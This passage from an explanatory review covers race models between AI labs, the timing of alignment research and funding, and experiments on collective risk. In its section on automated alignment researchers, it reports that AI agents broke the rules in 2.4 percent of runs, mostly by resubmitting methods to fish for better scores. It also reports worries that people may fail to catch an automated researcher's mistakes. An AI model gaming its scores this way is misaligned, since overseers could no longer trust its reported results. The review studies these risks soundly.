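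Gan holds safety research at 5 percent of compute in all these calculations, then tests a larger share. The test is relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. This is partly because half of the learning in the model happens without any dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the share produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. Better safety also makes moving fast less dangerous, so the labs put the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research and leave none for customers. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the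 risk to 4.1 percent.

Gan finds that publishing all capability findings immediately would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead of the others, so speed would not improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. All labs would work from the same frontier, and each lab's research would advance it for everyone. Each lab would therefore weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time, as a common rule does. Real publication falls short of this, and it also helps foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. The result does not apply to publishing *safety* findings, because labs would still race for the prize.

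The 18 months and the 75 percent describe a scenario. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. He assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and sets κ to produce that result, so the model does not independently predict how fast labs race. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the prize explains less than half of the gap on average over the two orders of removal. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the uncounted danger would already push labs to put more than half their compute into capability research.

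### When labs slow down without government

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximizing labs would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each lab can change its speed at any moment, from a full stop to an all-out race. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate, more slowly than the labs can advance at top speed. A catastrophe that ends both labs' profits can happen only while the more advanced lab is above the threshold.

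The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for AI development to get ahead of safety. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a lab's profits by 40 percent a year, that a rival doing so lowers them by 20 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the yearly rate of catastrophe is the same however far ahead of safety the labs are.

- Below 10 percent a year, the labs race. Racing together makes profits grow 10 points faster than moving at the pace of safety, which more than compensates for the danger.
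- Between 10 and 20 percent, they may race or hold back. Both would prefer to hold back, but a lab that expects its rival to race does better to race as well.
- Above 20 percent, racing is no longer stable. A lab that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth but escapes a larger danger.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 5 and 10 percent, because the labs would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. If the labs have already gone far beyond the safety threshold, they keep racing because they would give up too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

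In the middle range, restraint also depends on how quickly labs learn about each other's unreleased models. A lab that secretly speeds up gains a lasting lead before its rival can respond. If the delay in detection is long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile and labs stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers labs that cannot restart once they stop. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a lab would stop if its rival's technology stopped advancing. If labs learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and a catastrophe is certain. The same happens if labs think their rival is too likely to be a "crazy type" that will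 never stop.

Transparency therefore generally helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while information adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the information differs. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh's labs can see what a rival is doing and respond, which makes restraint worth trying. This is also why greater danger can slow their labs but not Tan's, which have no reason to expect a rival to wait if they do.

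Competition can even delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but some may wait too long so that rivals make the first mistakes.

### Research budgets and long projects

These models differ in what a developer can decide, which limits what they imply about spending on research.

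| Model | What each developer chooses | What determines safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of precaution | The winner's precautions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split of resources between speed and safety | The resources left for safety |
| Gan | Share of compute for capability research | Knowledge from a safety share that Gan sets |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Speed of development | Progress at an outside rate |
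| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | How far the leading lab goes |

Tan and Choi's group also study when to deploy, not how much to spend on research. The labs in Gan's model would spend far more on safety if they could choose, but only because they have no income from customers to lose when they move compute away from serving them. Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's can predict a research budget.

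Only the first two models in the table let developers trade safety against speed. Both imply that more competitors usually mean less safety, and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closest to predicting a budget. But in both, developers decide only once, so a change in timelines cannot affect their decision, and a safety test in the week before release counts the same as a theory programme that began ten years earlier. The models are therefore evidence that competition reduces safety work in general, but not that it reduces long-horizon work in particular.

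Competition may well divert fewer resources from some long-horizon work than from other safety research. The trade-off between speed and safety is strongest when the same resource could serve either purpose, as a chip can. A mathematician who works on agent foundations uses few chips and might add little to the next model, so moving that person to capability research would hardly help a lab win. If so, racing mainly threatens safety research that needs a lot of compute or experienced engineers, and free-riding is the bigger problem for theory.

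Racing also shortens the time available. A five-year project begun at the start of Gan's takeoff period would finish within the 69 months of the common rule, but more than three years after the 18-month race ended.

The models disagree about whether better safety research would slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, while in Gan's it makes labs race harder. If safety research became 25 percent more productive in Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their speed unchanged. But racing labs would raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. The models differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's labs can avoid danger completely by staying behind the safety threshold, whereas Gan's labs always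 face some danger and accept more in exchange for speed. Better safety research is beneficial in both models, but only Fudenberg and Koh's supports funding it as a way to slow labs down.

The cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model could produce a sudden change that looks like evidence for the threshold claim. As AI becomes more dangerous, labs might switch from racing to restraint when the danger passes a certain level. At intermediate levels of danger, they could switch without any new danger because each came to expect restraint from the other. Neither change would require a shorter timeline. The changes also wouldn't necessarily bring more money for alignment research, since a lab that slows down can use the spare compute to serve customers, as labs do in Gan's model.

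## Models of timing: how timelines change the value of long projects

The race models don't let developers choose when to start a project, but a developer that has this choice must consider how long the work takes and how long it must wait for the benefit. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how this can produce a threshold measured in years, though it doesn't describe how any company plans.

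### A known arrival date

Suppose a developer knows exactly when transformative AI will arrive. An alignment project takes L years and costs C, which the developer pays at the start. The result is worth V in total when transformative AI arrives. The developer captures a share s of that value, because rivals benefit too. It discounts future gains at a rate r.

Finishing early gains nothing, since the result is useful only on arrival, and starting early means paying sooner. The developer therefore waits until exactly L years remain. At that point its share of the benefit is worth sV·e^(−rL), and the project is worth starting only if this is at least C, which means

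L ≤ ln(sV/C)/r

If a project's benefit V is ten times its cost C, the developer's share s of that benefit is a quarter, and its discount rate r is 15 percent, the longest project it will fund takes 6.1 years. If the developer captured the whole benefit, the limit would be 15.4 years. If it still captured a quarter but had a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit would be 18.3 years.

Spending on each project is zero until L years before arrival and then jumps to C, which fits the threshold claim exactly. The captured share and the discount rate affect whether a project ever starts, but not when. With a limit of 6.1 years, the developer never funds a ten-year project, however short its timeline becomes.

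Although each project has a sharp threshold, total spending across a whole research budget would grow quickly every year, because lead times vary. Suppose the developer has six projects that take one, two, three, four, five and six years. Each costs $60 million, which it pays in equal yearly instalments. Six years before arrival, the developer spends $10 million a year, all on the longest project. As the shorter ones start, the yearly total rises to $22 million, then $37 million, $57 million, $87 million and finally $147 million.

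### An uncertain arrival date

Nobody knows the date, so suppose instead that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time, at a yearly rate h. The expected wait is then 1/h years. If it arrives before the project ends, the work is worthless. Starting the project today is worth

sV · h/(h + r) · e^(−(h + r)L)

The fraction h/(h + r) is what a dollar paid when transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, would be worth today. The last factor combines the chance that transformative AI does not arrive during the L years the project needs with the discounting over those years.

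For a six-year project, the formula gives the values below, as fractions of sV. The last column shows the values if AI systems can take over an unfinished project and still deliver a fifth of its value.

| Expected wait | Developer, discounting at 15% | Charity, discounting at 2% | Developer, if AI can take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 0.061 | 0.45 | 0.085 |
| 10 years | 0.089 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
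| 3 years | 0.038 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When the expected wait falls from thirty years to ten, the project becomes more valuable to the developer because the benefit is closer. When the wait falls further to three years, the project loses more than half of that value because it has only a 14 percent chance of finishing in time. A project of this length is worth most when the expected wait is ten years, compared with about five years for a two-year project and about seventeen for a twelve-year project. A developer whose timeline keeps shortening should therefore move from long projects to short ones.

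The charity loses little by waiting, so shorter timelines mainly raise its chance of being too late. The same news about AI could lead a company to start a six-year project and a charity to drop it. But if AI can take over unfinished work, a project's value to the developer keeps rising as timelines shorten, and the case for abandoning long projects disappears.

Uncertainty about the date also increases the benefit a developer needs to justify a long project. A developer that knows the date funds a six-year project if its share of the benefit is 2.5 times the cost, but one that is uncertain needs a share more than 11 times the cost, even at the most favourable expected wait. If the share is 12 times the cost, the developer starts the project only while the expected wait is between about 7 and 15 years. A developer whose expected wait dropped from 20 years to 5 after a single breakthrough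 would skip that range and never fund the project.

These windows open and close at different times for projects with different costs, benefits and lead times, and developers disagree about h, the yearly rate of arrival. Many small jumps in spending would therefore add up to what looks like a gradual change. Each project's value also changes slowly with h. When h triples from one in thirty to one in ten, the six-year project's value to the developer rises by less than half. Total spending would rise sharply only if most projects were close to being worthwhile when timelines changed, or if timelines changed by a very large amount.

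Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive using a distribution that peaks early and has a long tail, rather than a constant yearly rate. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years, such as a book, keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that when the option that seems best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them. He concludes that people working on the transition to AI probably undervalue slow projects.

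Ord's 80 percent does not include discounting. If AI arrives at the constant rate that gives the same one in five chance, a developer that discounts at 15 percent would value a five-year project at only 9 percent of sV. Most of the difference comes from discounting rather than disagreement about when AI will arrive.

### Early work and late work

The calculation treats a project as equally useful whenever someone does it. Ord (2014) questioned this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. A researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find that the real problem was a different one, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved this one anyway. A survey at the time gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI. Because that was so far off, Ord thought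 research on such a specific problem could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work, such as changing direction or training, is worth more the earlier it happens. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord's final reason for starting early, and the one closest to lead times, is that some research has many stages that must be done in order, so extra people cannot make up for lost years. He was least certain of this reason because the examples he knew from business needed a couple of years at most. Commenters on the essay added that the two kinds of work depend on each other, since a field attracts researchers by doing interesting research, not by talking about it.

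A company has less reason than a charity to do the early work that Ord favours. It has just as much trouble predicting which research will be useful, but it gets less of the benefit from growing the field, because most of the people it draws in will work for someone else. For a self-interested developer, then, Ord's argument mostly supports waiting.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave two reasons to do more research early. First, only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives later. Second, if research has diminishing returns, an extra hour does more good on the problem that will receive fewer hours in total. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of total work adds about the same chance of solving it.

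To compare the two cases, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within twenty years and "later" meant the fifty years after that. The median estimates were:

- AI arriving soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI arriving later.
- Work aimed at the soon case was 1.5 times as well targeted, because people could see more clearly what would help.
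- The later case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these factors makes extra work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later case. A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase now leaves the total permanently 1 percent higher. Under this assumption, relative value depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on total future work. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much, which makes work on the soon case 0.66 times as valuable.

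The individual estimates varied widely. The first model's answer is 0.12 using the lowest estimates and about 150 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt still concluded that neither case is worth orders of magnitude more than the other, and he took the models as weak support for putting more work into the soon case. He also noticed a personal reason for neglecting the soon case. If AI has only a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, anyone who prepares for that will most likely seem, in hindsight, to have wasted their time, and few people want to spend a career that way. A research manager who has to defend a budget every year might be reluctant for the same reason.

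### Spending schedules for a fund

Both arguments concern which work to do and when. A funder with savings also has to decide how fast to spend them. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treat everyone who donates to reduce AI risk as a single fund that wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. Without its optional features, their model has three parts:

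- Savings, M, earn a return a and fall by the amount spent each year, x: dM/dt = a·M − x
- Research, R, accumulates with diminishing returns: dR/dt = x^η
- If AGI arrives when the stock of research is R, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−l(R − R0)))

The last formula is an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps little at first, a great deal around R0, and little again after that. The parameter l sets how steep the middle is. The fund weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year. The full model also lets the fund buy influence over AI developers, reduces the value of old research by about 3 percent a year, and applies a 2 percent discount rate to account for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

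Cook guessed most of the inputs. The fund starts with $4 billion and earns 20 percent a year, falling to 8.5 percent. He set η at 0.3, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research. A fund that squeezed ten years of spending into one late year would therefore get a fifth as much research as one that spread it evenly.

The best plans spend the following average shares of the fund per year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

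| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. All the recommended rates are higher than that, even with a median AGI arrival date of 2050, so the model does not support waiting until AGI is close to start spending.

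In the model, moving the median date from 2040 to 2030 more than quadruples the best spending rate if safety is hard, but raises it by less than half if safety is easy. The S-shaped curve may explain the difference. When the problem is hard and the date is distant, a fund does better to save until it can afford enough research to reach the steep part of the curve. When the date is near, it cannot save for long.

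A simpler model, in which a fund decides once a decade and values any money left over after AGI arrives, comes closer to producing a real threshold. If the median forecast for AGI is about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the fund should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is a decade away, the fund should spend 5 percent a year immediately. The threshold is therefore a timeline of decades, and spending stays low even when AGI is expected sooner than that.

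In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending peaks after the most likely year of arrival. This can be reasonable, despite the objection that it is too late, because in long-tailed distributions the most likely year comes well before the median. *Broad Timelines* describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent. A fund that grows fast enough can therefore gain by keeping much of its money for later years.

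That depends on the growth continuing. Cook based the 20 percent on the growth of wealth among donors in the effective altruism movement. He put that wealth at $32.3 billion in 2022, more than half of it the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month after the model appeared. With lower growth, the model's optimal spending rates are lower, though still above the actual ones. A funder worried about losing all its savings would have a reason to spend sooner.

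The model allows for a "fire alarm", a moment when the fund learns that AGI is definitely close and can spend heavily. An alarm that lets it spend 20 percent of its money in the last year raises the chance of success by 56 percent relative to no alarm. Surprisingly, it also raises the best rate of spending before the alarm. A reviewer found that the value of spending after the alarm depends on the units used for money, which should make no difference, so this part of the model is unreliable. The main results leave the alarm out.

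Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest omission is research funded by others. A fund that expects AI companies to spend heavily near the end might save less for that period, or concentrate on work the companies will not do. The companies might in turn respond to the fund. Planning one fund's spending then becomes a game between several players, which the model cannot solve.

### Compute during the takeoff period

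Gan's paper on compute allocation covers only the takeoff period, which lasts about 18 months at full speed, whereas funds plan over decades. In the paper, a regulator sets how one lab divides its compute. The regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed.

Gan finds that safety compute should come early relative to customer compute. In his baseline case, the ratio of safety to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month, as long as no other limit binds. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger, so it protects more the earlier the lab gains it. A given share of compute also becomes more valuable to customers as the lab's stock of chips grows and its models improve. Only discounting favors the opposite order, and it has little effect over 18 months.

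A lab can take the extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's baseline comparison, this removes 25 percent more danger per unit of compute than taking it from customers. But it also delays when the lab finishes its research and can give the freed chips to customers. If customers could then use more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute, they lose so much from the delay that it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their service during the takeoff period and safety compute is concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with.

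Gan cites two older models of economic growth that point the other way, one by Jones (2016) and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). In both, society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer, if extra consumption quickly loses its value. People who already have plenty gain little from more income but still have their lives to lose, so safety spending comes late.

Gan traces the disagreement to three of his own assumptions. He values a unit of customer service equally whenever customers receive it, treats the danger as over once takeoff ends, and assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, not the amount. The third assumption is easy to doubt, since a lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many safety experiments. If the compute-dependent part of safety research grew instead with the square root of the lab's total stock of compute, the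 growth of compute would no longer be a reason to do safety work early, although the shrinking danger ahead still would be.

Gan's result could also reverse if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. In his baseline, this is possible only if productivity rises more than about threefold over the takeoff period. The result also does not cover the years before takeoff. A lab could follow Gan's plan exactly and spend almost nothing on alignment until AI began to automate the lab's engineering, which would look like a clear case of the threshold claim.

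### The case for waiting

Some people who work on AI safety expect research to become far more productive near the end, when researchers have more capable systems to study. They also expect companies, governments and the public to put more into safety once the danger feels immediate. If a year near the end is worth two years now, losing a year now to gain six months later is an even trade. The argument can favour saving money for later, and it can also favour building AI sooner if that lengthens the final period. Part of the argument assumes the threshold claim, because it relies on a late rise in safety investment that nobody has yet seen in full.

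Suppose that Ord's tenfold difference applies exactly, so that research in the final year before a known date is ten times as productive as research in the nine years before it. A developer has $10 million for the decade and faces Cook's diminishing returns. Ignoring interest, spending everything in the final year produces only about 5 percent more research than spending $1 million a year. Under the best plan, the developer spends about $280,000 in each of the first nine years and $7.5 million in the last, which produces more than 20 percent more research than either alternative. This 27-fold increase in the budget is much larger than any in the earlier calculations. It comes from the change in research productivity, and knowing the date only tells the developer when to increase spending.

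With an uncertain date, waiting is a gamble. Suppose that the cost of a project falls at a yearly rate g as research tools improve, and that the developer can start whenever it likes. It does best to wait until the cost has fallen to

(r + h)/(r + h + g)

of what the project would be worth to it. With r at 15 percent, g at 50 percent and an expected wait of ten years, it starts when the cost is a third of that value. With an expected wait of three years, it starts when the cost is about half. A shorter timeline makes the developer less willing to wait for cheaper research, but it may also reduce the value of a long project, as the table above shows. Spending could also rise while timelines stayed the same, simply because research had become cheap enough.

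The case for waiting is stronger for money than for people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If this happens by 2027, experienced researchers can act immediately, but a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new projects and new staff take time. A later date allows more time to build organisations. It also makes a slower takeoff more likely, in which funders could pay for AI systems that do research as well as people for an extended period. They could run as many copies as the available compute allowed, without recruiting or training anyone. The note tentatively concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most effect if full automation is two to ten years away, with people best placed to help near the start of that range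 and funders near the end.

### What automated researchers can do so far

A developer's best reason to postpone alignment research is the hope that AI will do it later. Two studies from August 2026 partly tested whether AI can do this research, and the results differed sharply between work that researchers can score and work that they have to judge.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned five AI agents to each of ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and those on the same problem could read one another's results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues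 rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, copied a stronger model's answers or used test data.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

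The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. But starting the agents from a human idea did not help them, which suggests that they needed little guidance on this kind of task. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, against 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

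In all of this work, the agents had a score to improve, but no benchmark exists for new or rare failures. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research will advance more slowly than automated capability research, which gets clearer and faster feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks they cannot supervise well, and so trust a system they should not. Even with clear scores, the agents broke the rules in 2.4 percent of Chen and colleagues' runs, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score by chance.

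Choosing what to work on is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly ahead. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Almost all the other models, including some that lead on other tests, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

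With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 also scored 69 percent on a set of pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time.

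These results favour postponing work that can be scored clearly, such as reducing flattery, because agents already do it cheaply. This is mostly short-horizon research, which customers reward anyway. Agent foundations and similar theory have no benchmark, and progress depends on judging which ideas are promising. A developer who postpones this theory is relying on future agents to have that judgment, which the best models barely showed in August 2026. Waiting also requires some spending now, because someone has to build the tests before agents can use them.

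## Laboratory experiments on races and shared risks

The models so far assume that developers work out and make their best move. Experimenters can test part of this assumption by paying people to play simplified versions of the same games. They can change one condition, such as the size of a danger, and see how behaviour changes. The stakes range from a few pounds to about €40 per person.

### A two-player race

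Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, 340 of whom finished the task. Each player ran a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The main reward was a prize of 100 units, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end, which players split if they tied.

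The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Both players could see each other's choices and progress. A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but a player who lost the race faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

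Two players who always chose safe could expect to earn £1.18 each. The table compares this with their expected earnings if both always chose unsafe. It also compares the model's prediction for self-interested players with what people did after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose unsafe | Model's prediction | Actual share of unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
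| 10% | £1.22 | Nearly always unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | £0.54 | Nearly always unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | £0.14 | Nearly always safe | 56% |

When the risk is 60 percent, both players would earn more if both stayed safe, but each has an incentive to deviate. Against someone who always chooses safe, a single unsafe choice wins by half a step, at a risk of about 7 percent in a nine-round race. When the risk is 90 percent, a player facing an unsafe rival does better by staying half a step behind and losing, so unsafe play is no longer worth the risk.

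People reacted to the risk far less than the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare risks of 60 and 90 percent, and they found no difference in behavior between the two. They added the 10 percent version after seeing that players were not behaving as expected, and the gap of 8 percentage points between it and the others is only just statistically significant. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by their choices among gambles, did not predict their choices in the game either.

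Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. It reproduces the overall pattern, but only if earnings have little influence on which strategies players imitate and players often switch strategy at random. They chose those settings to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

The opponent's last move predicted behaviour better. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe, a player's chance of choosing unsafe rose from, for example, 50 percent to about 70 percent. Some of this effect may only reflect that certain pairs were more aggressive throughout. An analysis that allowed for such differences found a smaller effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

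The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. When a player had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect of being further behind is slightly negative, perhaps because unsafe choices put people ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though the idea is plausible and fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know they are weak take more risks.

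Every player had a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much competition contributed to unsafe choices. And a setback could hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster at one lab harms all the labs.

### Paying into a shared fund

Economists and biologists have studied climate change with games in which a group has to raise enough money to avoid a shared loss. These games are closer to the problem of funding research than the race experiment, in which players had no research to pay for.

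*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known version. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120; otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

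Some of these failures made sense. A player who paid a fair share of €20 into a successful fund kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep €4 on average at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Groups facing the lowest risk were right not to reach the target, and groups at 50 percent had nothing to gain from reaching it. Failure left everyone worse off only at 90 percent, and most of the groups that failed there came close to the target. As in the four-lab model, the threshold is a level of perceived danger.

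In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated the 90 percent version without mentioning the climate. About two thirds of 12 groups succeeded. Game theory suggests that players who know the deadline should put off paying, but these groups paid close to the steady rate they needed, about 12 units a round. Their payments dipped slightly after the fifth round and recovered in the last round.

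They then made the deadline uncertain. In one version, the game could end in any round from the eighth onward, and in another from the sixth, though it still lasted ten rounds on average. The more uncertain the deadline was, the more people paid in the first five rounds. About as many groups succeeded as before when the uncertainty was mild, but fewer did when it was greater, because players hesitated to pay even more early on without knowing whether others would. Contributions also became less equal. In the groups that succeeded under uncertainty, players tended to give more after the others had given more.

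This is the closest experimental equivalent of an uncertain timeline, and it is evidence against the idea that people naturally hold back until the end is near. But each version had only 12 to 15 groups, and the game leaves out most of a developer's reasons for waiting. Money that players held back earned no interest and could not buy better research later. The game also leaves out lead time, since a payment in the final round counted as much as one in the first.

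### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in those games all knew that 120 units would prevent the loss, but nobody knows how much alignment research would make advanced AI safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effects of this kind of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and had another €20 that they could not spend on chips. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. They then decided once how much to pay, so the experiment provides no evidence about early versus late payment.

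When the students knew that 150 chips were enough, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the target but not the damage, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group did. Groups bought 77 chips on average, about half of what they bought when the target was certain, even though they proposed higher targets. In the certain version, 98 percent of students paid at least what they had pledged, but 82 percent paid less when the target was uncertain.

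The incentives explain the difference. If the target is exactly 150 and the others have bought their share, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also earns the buyer €0.05, for a total of €0.20, far less than the €1 it costs. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, each again has an incentive to free-ride on the others' purchases. Research spending in the four-lab model creates the same incentive, because no single dollar decides the outcome.

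The last chip is worth buying if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

where R is the width of the range in which the target might lie. Cooperation should therefore collapse once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with narrower ranges.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who paid at least their pledge |
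| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by five chips at each end removed almost all of this success, as the formula predicts.

The effect is weaker when people can watch one another pay over several rounds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew this was the target. When the target could be anything up to $240, three of ten raised that much. Payments held steady in the groups that knew the target and declined in those that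 did not.

### News in the middle of the game

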